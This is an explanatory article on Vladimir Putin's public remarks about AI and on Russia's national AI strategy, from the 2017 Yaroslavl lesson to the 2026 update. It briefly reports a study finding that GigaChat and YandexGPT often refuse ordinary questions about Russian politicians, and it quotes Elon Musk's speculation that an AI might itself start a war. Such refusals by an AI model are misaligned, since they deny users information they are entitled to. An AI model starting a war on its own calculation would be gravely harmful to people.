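# Putin's public statements on AI and Russia's national AI strategy

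## What did Putin say about AI in 2017, and what did he mean?

Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, made his best-known remark about artificial intelligence (AI) on 1 September 2017, when he told an audience of school pupils that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He has spoken publicly about AI every year since 2019, giving most of his speeches on it at AI Journey, a Moscow conference run by Sber, Russia's largest bank. Sber is majority state-owned, is led by German Gref, and develops a large language model called GigaChat. Putin looked over assistants built on GigaChat at the 2025 conference, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* (2025). The Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry), headed by Maksut Shadayev, is responsible for digital policy.

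A Russian president's speech has no legal force by itself. Afterwards the Kremlin often issues written instructions that give named officials a task and a deadline. For bigger matters Putin signs a decree, as he did in October 2019 to approve the national AI strategy. That decree, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), ordered a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", a yearly progress report to the president and money in every draft budget to 2030. A federal project is a spending programme, and a national project is a group of them. Some officials act on a speech before written orders arrive. In November 2024 the Education Ministry rewrote a school lesson in mid-semester around what Putin had just said about AI, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new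 ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024).

### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin held a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. He was also there to meet pupils at a careers forum. Presidential Library's *President of Russia* (2017) announced that representatives of Roscosmos (the space corporation), Rosatom (the state nuclear company) and the Kurchatov Institute (a nuclear research centre) would help talented pupils decide what to do with their lives. Pupils and teachers from 16,000 schools took part, and the total audience passed a million, according to *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*, a report by RT, Russia's state-funded foreign broadcaster.

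*National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), the Kremlin's English transcript reproduced by the website Russialist, covers only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. He told the pupils that competition is "always strong and even fierce", conceded that some countries have better technology than Russia, and named fields worth going into, including space, energy, biology and cognitive science. He presumably turned to AI later in the 45-minute lesson, while talking with the pupils. English readers know that part from journalists' translations, which differ.

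Together, their reports give a fairly coherent account of what Putin said. He called AI the future of all humankind, not only of Russia, and said it brings colossal opportunities, and threats that are hard to foresee. He said that whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world. He added that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share AI with everyone else as it already shared nuclear technology.

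The Moscow Times published the fullest English version of Putin's remarks. In it, he predicted that drones would soon fight wars and that a side whose drones the enemy had destroyed would have to surrender. The version ends with him saying "we have to begin working on this today", so as not to wait at the back of the queue. It is unclear whether "this" meant drones, AI, or both, since the line comes straight after the forecast about drones.

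### Two translations and a Russian word

RT and the Associated Press report Putin's famous sentence in nearly the same words. RT has "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere" and "will become the ruler of the world", while Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) has "the one who becomes the leader" and "will be the ruler".

The important differences are in the sentences around it. On monopoly, RT quoted only the word "monopolize", while AP quoted a whole clause, "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". GantNews, an American local news site, gave a third version, in which no particular "pair of hands" should get the monopoly. RT quoted the nuclear comparison in the offer to share, while AP summarized the offer as a promise to share know-how. AP mentioned the drones, but RT did not. The headlines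 left out the threats, the monopoly, the offer and the drones.

None of these reports printed the Russian. A Russian text of the "ruler of the world" line exists from 30 May 2019, when Putin used it again at a meeting on AI at School 21, a Moscow programming school that the state and Sberbank (now Sber) had set up. *Prospects for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Bagdasaryan and Baldin, 2020) quotes the Kremlin's record. Putin began "Уже говорил и хочу ещё раз повторить" ("I have already said this and want to repeat it once more"), then said that if someone manages to secure a monopoly in AI, "тот станет властелином мира" ("that one will become *vlastelin* of the world"). Since he said he was repeating himself, he very likely used *vlastelin* in 2017 too. The word, which appears in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*, means a lord or master and sounds grand and slightly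 storybook, so "ruler" is a fair but flat translation.

Putin did repeat the claim in 2019. The state news agency TASS reported it the same day in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019), as did the American defence site Defense One in *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019). But his wording changed from 2017, when he said the *leader* in AI would rule the world and then added a worry about monopoly, to 2019, when he said the *monopolist* would rule it.

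### Three ways to take it

Many people took Putin's sentence about AI to mean that Russia intends to lead in AI and dominate through it. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* opened with "the country" that masters AI becoming the leader "in military might", but Putin mentioned neither a country nor military might in that sentence.

Other evidence gives this reading some support. Putin did talk about drone wars and about starting work at once. East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students* noted that the Defence Ministry had announced in April 2017 that it would supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025. In July, Tactical Missiles Corporation, a large Russian arms maker, had announced plans for AI missiles. Putin had also told the pupils in his opening remarks that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty.

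Putin's wording counts against reading the remark as a bid for world domination. He mentions Russian leadership only after an "if", then offers to share the technology. The offer is less generous than it sounds, because Russia sells power reactors to other countries but does not hand out its warheads, and a country that buys a reactor usually depends on the seller for years. Sharing AI "the same way" as nuclear technology would make Russia a supplier with customers. The full wording therefore shows a wish to compete and to profit from winning, but not a plan to rule anybody.

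The remark's wording fits better with a warning against monopoly. All the fuller reports include that warning in some form, and by 2019 Putin had moved it into the famous sentence. One would also expect such a warning from a country that is behind, because if it does not expect to win, it has good reason to hope that nobody wins outright. Putin had just admitted to the same pupils that others had better technology.

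Putin's remedy for a monopoly on AI was domestic capacity and money, not international control. In the Russian text of his 2019 remarks, he used the verb *obespechit'*, "to secure", both for the monopoly someone else might gain and for the "technological sovereignty" Russia must have, meaning the ability to have AI without depending on foreigners. At the same meeting he called for much more research funding, and a deputy prime minister, Maksim Akimov, put the cost of the proposed federal project at about $1.3 billion over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). The national AI strategy followed that October. In 2023 he directed his complaint about monopoly at the West.

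How seriously he took the "threats" is harder to judge. On 21 September 2017, three weeks after Yaroslavl, he toured the Moscow office of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. According to Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed*, he asked the company's head, Arkady Volozh, when AI would "eat us". After a pause, Volozh said, "I hope never." He explained that AI was a tool like others, and that excavators dig better than a person with a shovel but do not eat people. Putin answered that excavators "don't think".

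The objection is reasonable, because the comparison with excavators leaves out the one property of AI that prompted the question. Still, this was a single exchange at a heavily managed event. The Moscow Times' *Here's What You Missed From Putin's Visit to Yandex* (2017) collected reports that Yandex had forbidden staff to leave their seats even for the bathroom, and that the Kremlin had asked for "young and optimistic faces". Putin also teased the voice assistant Alisa by asking whether anyone was mistreating it. The official notice, Presidential Library's *The President of Russia* (2017), covered the assistant and a driverless car but left out the question about being eaten. Putin may have been joking when he asked it. He was still asking about the dangers of AI in August 2026, when he asked a young scientist in Novosibirsk what threats it poses to people, according to NeMoskva's *Gray matter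 is shrinking* (2026). By then he had a milder worry of his own, that people who only press buttons would grow stupid.

Putin's audience was teenagers choosing a career, with employers from the space and nuclear industries present, and he had just told them that the earlier they chose, the better. RT reported that he also talked about cognitive science and about operating machines by eye movement. "Whoever leads in this will be lord of the world" sounds like a line meant to recruit teenagers, which would explain the storybook word "lord" and perhaps the bluntness.

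Putin probably meant the line as more than a flourish for schoolchildren, because he was still repeating it and claiming credit for it nine years later. He used it again in 2019 in front of ministers, who had chosen their careers long before. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he told AI Journey that the countries leading in AI would become masters of the world, and added that he had said so ten years ago (it was nine). Most likely, Putin was recruiting in 2017 and told the recruits something he believed, which was that AI brings power, that Russia is behind, and that Russia would suffer if someone else alone gained that power.

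### How the sentence became a standard quotation

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did more than anyone to spread Putin's remark. On 4 September 2017, by the date in TechSpot (2017), he shared an article about it and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." In a second post he added that an AI might start the war itself if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win. Putin had mentioned drones and surrender, but it was Musk who brought up a world war. Many later reports quoted the two men together.

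The next day, Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agreed with both Putin and Musk in a commentary for CNN, which CNAS summarised in *Putin and Musk are right* (2017). Allen wrote that no head of state had spoken so frankly about this before, but that security leaders in the United States and China increasingly thought the same. He expected AI to change warfare as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had. He treated Putin's sentence more as evidence of a view that governments shared than as a fact about Russia.

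Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, a short article for Fortune, was more careful. Meyer wrote that some "more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as saying Russia would use AI to take over the world, which was "not quite what he said". Meyer pointed to Putin's line about monopoly and likened it to the fear, held by Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the first project to reach superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might improve it so fast that no rival could catch up. Meyer was right about the text, but the link to superintelligence is his own, and nothing in the reported remarks suggests that Putin had it in mind.

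The caution did not catch on. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with the claim that Putin had brought AI "to the forefront of international politics". His opening quotation included Putin's mention of unpredictable threats but left out what Putin went on to say about monopoly. The same year, *AGI Safety Literature Review* cited the remark as typical of "arms race" rhetoric and misquoted it, calling the winner merely "the leader in the world", a much weaker claim. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quoted it on its own as proof that Putin recognised AI's power, just after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's speculation that someone like Putin might give an AI dangerous goals. In 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* still presented it as "an outlook on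 geopolitical dominance".

The quote appeals to writers partly because it is convenient. RT's English version is fourteen words long and needs no context, and the speaker commands a nuclear arsenal. The sentence also doesn't specify who the "leader" is. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) noted on the day that it could be a company, a country or a region, so writers can apply the line to almost any contest.

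Another reason may be that anyone telling the story of a race between America and China for global dominance needs a rival who talks like one, and Putin does. A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) holds that this story began as a fiction and that people promote it almost exclusively in the West. Putin's words are not evidence of what Beijing wants, and they do not show that Russia was ever a contender.

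President Donald Trump has since made a similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. Trump went on to boast that America was ahead and would stay there. Putin, however, said in his next sentence that he hoped nobody would get a monopoly, which makes his remark awkward to quote in support of the argument that one's own country must win.

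## What has Putin asked for at AI Journey since 2019?

Putin signed Russia's first national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. In his first AI Journey speech, on 9 November, he presented it to the officials, companies and researchers who would have to carry it out. He has asked for something different nearly every year since, though he has always wanted Russia to lead in AI.

### The strategy he had already signed

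Sber led the drafting of the strategy at the Kremlin's request. The strategy does not mention the bank, but it gives companies a lasting role. Under the text translated in CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an association of AI developers and users helps the government write the action plan and propose amendments. Russia's largest companies founded such an association, the AI Alliance, at AI Journey in November 2019. Putin makes his yearly requests at a conference hosted by Sber, which helped write the policy and sells AI products.

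The strategy's aims are a better life for the population, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with "leading positions the world over" in AI. It argued that a few leading players were putting up barriers to keep everyone else out of the AI market, and that Russia would fall behind economically and technologically without competitive AI of its own. Putin had voiced the same worry about monopoly to the pupils in Yaroslavl. The strategy's grounds for optimism were Russia's strong mathematics teaching, school Olympiad winners and place among the top ten countries for papers in physics, mathematics and chemistry.

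Under the strategy, by 2024 Russia was to have many more AI specialists and research papers, shared datasets, new data centres, and microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world. By 2030 it was to have data centres running on Russian chips, AI software companies among the world market leaders, and no shortage of specialists. Almost none of these targets has a number. The usual wording is "a significant increase", and the strategy leaves the figures to the action plan, so nobody could judge success from the strategy alone.

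The government had until 15 December 2019 to write the federal project that the decree ordered. The strategy called for amendments every three years, which made the first set due in October 2022. Putin signed them in February 2024, sixteen months late.

### From leadership to mass adoption, 2019 to 2022

| Year | Main demand at AI Journey, with any target |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Become one of the global leaders in AI, for defence as well as the economy |
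| 2020 | Treat AI as a lasting change and not as hype |
| 2021 | Make AI benefit people |
| 2022 | Adopt AI on a mass scale this decade |
| 2023 | Break the Western monopoly on AI |
| 2024 | Join the race for "strong" AI; put digital platforms across government and industry by 2030 |
| 2025 | Build data centres fed by nuclear power; add 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030 |
| 2026 | Extend the strategy to 2036 and approve a national action plan |

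In 2019 Putin told the conference that Russia should and could become "one of the global leaders" in AI, TASS reported. He listed the fields that depended on AI, from hospitals and transport to space, and ended with the country's defence. The strategy mentions national security but describes only civilian uses, such as equipment repair, logistics, medical diagnosis and public services, so someone who read only the strategy would have missed the military side of the policy, which Putin stated openly.

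He also warned that a country that refused to change could see its strength, however great today, fall to zero. State corporations and federal agencies were to take on the main responsibilities, and he said he would judge them largely by what they did for the country's technological strength. He also hoped that AI would cure the "inertia and clumsiness" of the bureaucracy and let people see how officials reach decisions. That added transparency is doubtful, because the strategy itself describes neural networks as extremely difficult to interpret, and an official who relies on one may find it harder to explain a decision.

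In December 2020, when the pandemic had moved the conference online, Putin addressed his own officials more sharply. He said that AI was not a fashion that would fade, and that whole countries had "slept through" a technological breakthrough and vanished from the historical stage overnight. He wanted ministries, regions, state companies and universities to hear this. TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype, it will not 'fade away'* also reports that he compared the plans with Russia's railway building around 1900 and its electrification in the 1920s and 1930s, and called the coming change deeper than either. Both were state campaigns to spread technologies invented elsewhere across a huge country.

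Putin's later speeches fit the comparison. In 2021 his main point was that AI should benefit people, and in 2022, nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he called for mass adoption of AI within the decade. Adoption is an easier goal than leadership in research, because a country can put AI into every clinic and tax office without inventing any of it, provided it can still get the models and chips. In 2023 he turned to who controls the models and attacked the Western monopoly.

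### Reasoning models and the race for "strong" AI

In his speech of 11 December 2024, Putin discussed models that work through a problem in steps before answering, a new development that he said colleagues had just briefed him on. The Kremlin's transcript, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), shows him quoting Descartes ("I think, therefore I am") and admitting that he had not believed AI could transform the creative industries as it had. He said many experts expected better reasoning to lead to "strong" AI, meaning technologies that surpass humans in key activities. He told Russians that they had a duty to be "equal participants in the global race" to build it.

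Russia's 2019 strategy had already listed strong AI as a subject for basic research and warned that it might bring harm as well as benefit. In 2024 Putin described it as a race that was under way and that Russia had to be in. He proposed an international meeting in Russia to discuss the technology's future and respond to its risks, but he named no particular risk and suggested no limits.

Most of his concrete requests concerned government. Sber's language model was sorting the questions sent in for his annual televised phone-in, which call-centre workers and activists had previously sorted by hand. According to the Kremlin's account of the exhibition he toured that day, the editorial team now processed them ten times faster. Putin wanted to build on this experience with shared digital platforms in public administration, health care, manufacturing and transport by 2030, and wanted regions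 to provide many of their services with generative AI in the coming years.

Putin was less careful with evidence when he said that robberies in Moscow had fallen by a factor of 10.5 and burglaries by a factor of almost 35 "precisely because of the use of artificial intelligence". He gave no starting year and didn't compare Moscow with a city that lacked the technology. Crime falls for many reasons, and a drop that large would need a detailed explanation even if the police figures are right.

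### Alliances abroad

The 2024 conference also launched an alliance of national AI associations and development institutions from the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The alliance was open to other interested states. Putin promised technical help to "the Global South and East", including models in languages other than Russian, and said he hoped to borrow from partners too. Unlike his 2017 offer to share AI if Russia came to lead the field, this promise did not depend on Russia leading.

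On 28 May 2026, Putin announced an international AI alliance that would unite businesspeople and scientists from several countries, according to RT's *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). It may be an expansion of the 2024 body or a separate one. The members he described are associations, companies and researchers, and such an alliance does not commit any government to supply chips or money. When Putin returned to AI Journey in November 2026, his guest was Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, according to *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026) in the business daily Kommersant.

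### Electricity, agents and a strategy to 2036

In November 2025 Putin called for nuclear-powered data centres, which take years to build, and said AI should contribute 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030. That is about $134 billion at the exchange rate of November 2026. Measuring this contribution requires a judgement about how much growth to credit to AI. If a bank uses a model to approve loans faster, part of the extra income comes from the model and part from the bank's money, staff and customers. A ministry with a target to meet has an incentive to overstate the model's share.

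He also asked for a single headquarters to run AI policy. TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine* reports that he called for equal access to AI for everyone in Russia and warned against overusing it, for example in education. The headline comes from his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who said the next day that the president does not use AI in his own work. A year earlier, Putin had told officials that the state should set an example and "begin with ourselves".

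On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy, according to *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Балакирев, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster's site Vesti. He reasoned that a country leads by making people and autonomous systems work together well, and by rebuilding management, production and social services around that. He described the strategy as running to 2036, but the one he signed in 2019 runs to 2030. He most likely meant that the new version should run to 2036.

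He also asked for a national action plan and assigned it to the presidential AI commission, the coordinating body he had created that February, according to *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026) by Звезда, the Defence Ministry's television channel. Kommersant wrote that he wanted to "adjust" the plan, but in the quotation he says "approve". The quotation is more reliable, especially as Vesti had reported two days before the speech that officials had prepared a national plan for introducing AI. As in 2019, the work presented at the conference was already well advanced.

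His other proposals were more specific:

- **Data centres.** Putin wanted the state and private investors to build them together, quickly, and to connect them to power stations that already exist, Kommersant reported. The AI commission is to work out the scheme, according to the technology news site CNews. The day before the speech, CNews had reported his order for a programme of data centres in coal-mining regions, starting with Kuzbass in Siberia and Yakutia in the far northeast.
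- **Smartphones.** Every mobile operating system should offer a window in which the user picks an AI model, Russian ones included.
- **AI agents.** These are programs that act for a person or company, and Putin said they were already signing contracts and making payments. He wanted legal rules for them, with limits on their powers.
- **Critical infrastructure.** He called for protecting it from incidents involving AI, the business daily Vedomosti reported.

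The smartphone proposal extends a 2019 law that already requires sellers to preinstall Russian software on phones. The list for 2027 includes Alisa AI, Yandex's assistant, according to CNews. A choice window would be milder than preinstallation if it offers foreign models on equal terms, as CNews's headline implies. But the government may not keep the window neutral for long, since Putin complained in the same speech that employees, including civil servants, were using foreign models unofficially and putting personal data and trade secrets at risk.

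The data-centre proposals address a real constraint, since Putin named a shortage of electricity among the barriers to AI. Coal regions and existing power stations are sensible places to look for more. Russia can provide power and buildings more easily than computer chips, because it has plenty of fuel and long experience of building reactors, while the United States and its allies restrict chip exports to Russia.

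### What leadership came to mean

From 2019 to 2026, Putin consistently said that he wanted Russia among the leaders in AI and that time was short, and he expected the state and its big companies to do most of the work. Independence from foreign technology was already a principle of the 2019 strategy, before the sanctions of 2022 made it urgent.

Putin's account of how a country leads in AI changed most. The 2019 strategy measured leadership by papers, patents, specialists and chips. In 2024 Putin said that Russia must lead "not only in matters of creation, but also in the scale of using" AI. In 2026 he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, which the business news outlet RBC treated as a revision of his earlier statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

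There is a good argument for the revision, since a model that nobody uses adds nothing to an economy, and the countries that gained most from electricity were those that rebuilt their factories around it. The new definition is also convenient for Putin because Russia does not build the best models. If leadership depends on adoption, Russia can claim progress while relying on technology that others developed first, and the claim becomes harder to check.

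### Does Russia lead?

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said shortly before Putin's 2026 speech that Russia trails the leading AI developers by about six to eight months, Звезда reported. That estimate is probably too favorable to Russia. Shadayev heads the ministry responsible for closing the gap, and the report doesn't include the test he used or the developers he had in mind. A lag in months also covers only the quality of the best model, not how many people a country can serve with it, which depends on computing power, or whether its companies could have built it without first seeing how others did.

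Russia does worse in broader comparisons. In 2024 Tortoise Media, a British news company, placed it 31st of 83 countries in its Global AI Index, which combines measures of investment, innovation and use. China, India and Brazil, three of the BRICS partners to whom Putin was offering help that year, all ranked higher. The ranking depends heavily on how the measures are weighted, and it probably misses some military and state work, but no reasonable weighting would move a country from 31st place to the top.

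Ben Dubow, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argued in 2023 that Putin's own policies hold Russian AI back. The war's effects on chip supplies and the IT workforce support his case. After the invasion, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors, so Russia lost its main way to get the competitive chips it had promised for 2024 in its AI strategy. In December 2022, Shadayev told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left Russia that year. Under the strategy, Russia had planned to bring its leading specialists home and recruit foreign ones.

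Putin gave the opposite account in 2024, though he did not mention Dubow. He said the restrictions on Russia "push us to look for new solutions" and that Russian companies were finding them. He pointed to a new version of GigaChat from Sber, a new Yandex model, and progress at the bank T-Bank, the telecoms company MTS and the internet company VK. He is right that sanctions did not stop Russian companies from releasing models, and engineers can learn to do more with fewer chips when chips are scarce.

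But his examples do not show that the restrictions helped. They helped only if the companies are further ahead than they would have been with free access to chips and the specialists who left, which is hard to believe. Companies that have to replace chips their competitors can buy have less time to work on their models. Putin sounded less relaxed about restrictions in 2026, when he told the conference that Russia must not end up in a position where others cut it off from AI technology, according to Vedomosti.

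## What did the 2023 speech argue, and how did it change the strategy?

On 24 November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Putin told the AI Journey conference that Western AI models were excluding Russian culture and that Russia had to build its own. He announced a new edition of the national AI strategy, which he signed in February 2024. The new edition changed a good deal about computing, targets and regulation, but apparently very little about culture.

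### What Putin said

In remarks AP quoted at length in English, Putin called it "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible" for foreign AI to hold a monopoly in Russia. He said developers train many models on Western data for the Western market, so the models reflect Western ethics and policies "to which we object". He also said that a machine using only English-language data for a creative task may work as if Russian culture, science, music and literature "simply do not exist". He called this a digital "cancellation" of Russia and added that an AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic".

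According to the summary in Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), Putin thought the same could happen to other cultures, and he wanted a "multipolar" technological world. He proposed basing Russian AI on traditional culture to keep technical progress ethical, and named Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, along with the science-fiction writers Belyayev and Yefremov. But the phrase "traditional values" covers much more than literature, because the Kremlin also uses it for the conservative social policy that it sets against Western influence.

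Putin rejected bans on developing AI, arguing that the work would continue elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. He expected countries to agree on safety rules once they felt threatened by AI's uncontrolled spread. This is optimistic, because a government that feels threatened may instead race to develop AI, and Putin's argument against bans applies equally to any limit that a rival might ignore.

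Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* reports that the new strategy would expand research into generative AI and large language models. Putin asked for a scheme to give scientists access to Russia's supercomputers, with special benefits for students and schoolchildren, and for the machines' capacity to increase at least tenfold. He also wanted universities to train more highly skilled developers. According to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023), Russia was to become one of the world's "most comfortable jurisdictions" for AI from early 2024.

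Work on several of these promises had already begun, and the speech mostly gave a public reason for it. In September, Putin had ordered yearly budget funding for AI research, including large language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders State Support for AI as Race Heats Up* (2023). That month, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin chaired a session that set the goal of a "comfortable jurisdiction". A working group of officials, companies and researchers spent 2023 updating the strategy, according to Osadchuk (2025), who works at Digital Economy, which hosted the group.

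### The argument in steps

Put in order, Putin's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A model reflects the data that its developers train it on.
2. Developers train the leading models mainly on English-language data, for Western customers.
3. Those models therefore neglect or distort Russian culture.
4. People rely on such models more and more.
5. Foreign dominance of AI in Russia is therefore dangerous.
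6. Russia therefore needs its own models, based on its own languages and values.

The claim about training data is sound, and Russian officials had accepted it years before. According to the 2019 strategy, an unbiased result requires a representative, relevant and correctly labelled dataset. But developers also shape a model's answers by filtering the data, training the model to prefer some answers over others, and writing standing instructions for it. Those instructions are much easier to change than the whole model.

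*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested which side models take in disputes between countries. In one version, the prompts were in Russian and told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot. In disputes between Britain and China, Sber's GigaChat-Max then sided with China 100% of the time, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 94.7%, and the American model Llama 4 Maverick 89.5%. The percentages imply only 19 disputes, and a model told to be a Chinese patriot can be expected to favour China. Still, given the same instruction, the three models gave nearly the same verdicts despite their different makers and training data. When the researchers added a prompt against bias, Llama's figure fell to 73.7%, while GigaChat-Max's stayed at 100%.

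Putin was right that English dominates the training data of the best-known models. He exaggerated when he spoke of machines using "only" English, since these models write fluent Russian and could not have learned it without a great deal of Russian text. He was also wrong that Russian literature doesn't exist for them, as any leading chatbot can discuss Tolstoy at length.

A milder version of the complaint is more plausible, since a model trained on less Russian than English text is probably less accurate about ordinary Russian life. Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030* reports that Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sber, said Russian models handle local culture better and avoid mistakes such as misinterpreting the names of dishes. Sber sells one of those models, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it does illustrate the milder complaint, and such mistakes are much less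 serious than cancellation. Putin himself said that developers use English data because it is convenient and profitable, which would make the mistakes a result of neglect rather than a campaign against Russia.

Political bias is harder to judge. In a Russian study of how ChatGPT presents the Russia-Ukraine conflict, Baysha and Trofimov (2026) reasonably warn that a model trained on Western media can reproduce a Western view of world events. But measuring how far ChatGPT departs from Moscow's position doesn't show how accurate it is. For example, a model is correct to call Russia's 2022 attack an invasion, even though the Kremlin called it a "special military operation".

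Putin also treated two complaints as one, though they need different remedies. Developers can add Russian text if a model has too little information about Russia, but this may not change answers that the Kremlin finds too Western. A model trained on all of Chekhov could still produce arguments for same-sex marriage. Someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, and in Russia the state would have a lot of influence over that decision.

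People rely on AI more each year, and Putin wants them to. In the same speech, TASS reported, he said that doctors, teachers, builders and public administrators would be among the first to use it. If his adoption policy succeeds, it will matter more who controls the models.

### The best case for Putin's view

The strongest argument for domestic AI concerns dependence on foreign companies rather than xenophobia. A few foreign companies decide what their models learn, how they answer and who may use them. Russians have no influence over those decisions, and the companies answer to governments that are hostile to Moscow. Foreign firms have already withdrawn digital services from Russia. Diskin (2024), a legal scholar at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE), calls their coordinated withdrawal the "digital cancellation" of Russian citizens and treats it as a form of discrimination. Even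 if that legal argument is wrong, a government has reason not to run its hospitals on a service that could disappear overnight. This risk has little to do with culture, since an American company could just as easily switch off a model that represented Russian culture well.

Developers with no sympathy for Putin share part of his reasoning. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model that the Latvian company Tilde built to represent European languages more fairly. That goal makes sense only if existing models serve some of those languages badly.

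The same paper also describes developers deciding how much Russian material to train a model on. Tilde blocked websites on disinformation blacklists in every language, including Russian state media, and then filtered Russian-language text again by topic. It had good reason to do so, because Russian law suppresses other opinions on certain topics, so text from the Russian web disproportionately carries the state's view of them. The filtering was aimed at propaganda rather than Russian literature. Still, a Russian official could fairly cite it as proof that foreign developers make political judgements about Russian material.

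### Would Russian models be less biased?

Tilde's reason for filtering is also the main problem with Putin's remedy. If the law has already removed dissenting views from much of the Russian web, training a model on more of that text will teach it the state's view, even without an official order.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) provides some evidence about how Russian models behave. It measured how often models refused to answer questions about political figures. GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, the main language of their users, and most often about people born in Russia. Other models showed no such clear pattern in their home language, although the filtered consumer version of Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some of the refusals may only reflect ignorance, because the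 study sometimes counted a model as refusing when it said it didn't know the person. But GigaChat and YandexGPT also gave canned refusals, which ignorance doesn't explain well, and Russian models are unlikely to know least about Russians.

Refusing to answer is not propaganda, and Sber and Yandex may simply want to avoid legal trouble. Both have also released new models since the study. But the domestic models were the most likely to refuse questions asked in Russian about Russian politicians, so Putin's complaint about selective AI systems applies to them at least as well as to ChatGPT.

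Russia can also limit the danger of dependence without building everything itself. Anyone can download an open model, train it further on Russian text and run it on Russian computers, and its foreign maker cannot then withdraw it. Russian researchers already do this. Osadchuk describes iFORA, a research assistant that HSE built on open language models with extra training. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* reports that, during discussion of Russia's AI legislation, industry representatives said the country had no fully sovereign models because most relied on foreign components and open datasets. They also warned of a shortage of relevant Russian-language data, which is a problem for a policy of building on the riches of the Russian language.

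An adapted foreign model may keep some of the original's biases, and its users depend on foreign companies continuing to publish new versions. It is therefore sensible for Russia, as insurance, to keep people who can train a large model from scratch. But these risks are no reason to keep foreign models away from Russians who prefer them.

### What the February 2024 decree changed

Putin signed Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) confirms. The decree added about 40 pages of amendments to the strategy. Only twelve weeks had passed since the speech, so officials had probably drafted most of the amendments before he gave it.

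In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, three Sberbank employees (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) list the strategy's new sections, which cover support for developers, research, skills, adoption, trustworthy AI, regulation, international cooperation and expert support. The number of areas for regulation rose from 9 to 28. Much of that regulation is meant to help developers, for example by giving them access to anonymised personal and health data. But regulation was not developers' biggest problem, and in surveys the paper cites, only 22% of them saw it as a major obstacle in 2023, down from 35% in 2021.

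A bigger change is that the revised strategy provides for making AI adoption a condition of receiving subsidies, whereas the 2019 strategy encouraged companies to adopt it. Officials were also to include AI in every national project. Companies that want state money therefore have a reason to buy AI even if they have no use for it, so adoption figures should rise faster than productivity.

The revision also supplied some of the numbers that the 2019 text lacked. TASS reported three of them:

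| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales of AI development and operation services | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles |
| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | at least 80% |

The revised strategy should also add up to 11.2 trillion roubles to the economy, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024). Putin was very likely repeating this figure when he asked AI Journey for 11 trillion in November 2025. It is nearly 190 times the yearly sales target for AI services. Both numbers can be right, because most of the gain would go to companies that use AI rather than those that sell it, and the larger number may be a total over several years.

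The target for public trust in AI is odd because trust is valuable only if the systems are reliable. Officials can raise trust by making AI more reliable or by advertising it, and a survey would not show which one caused the increase.

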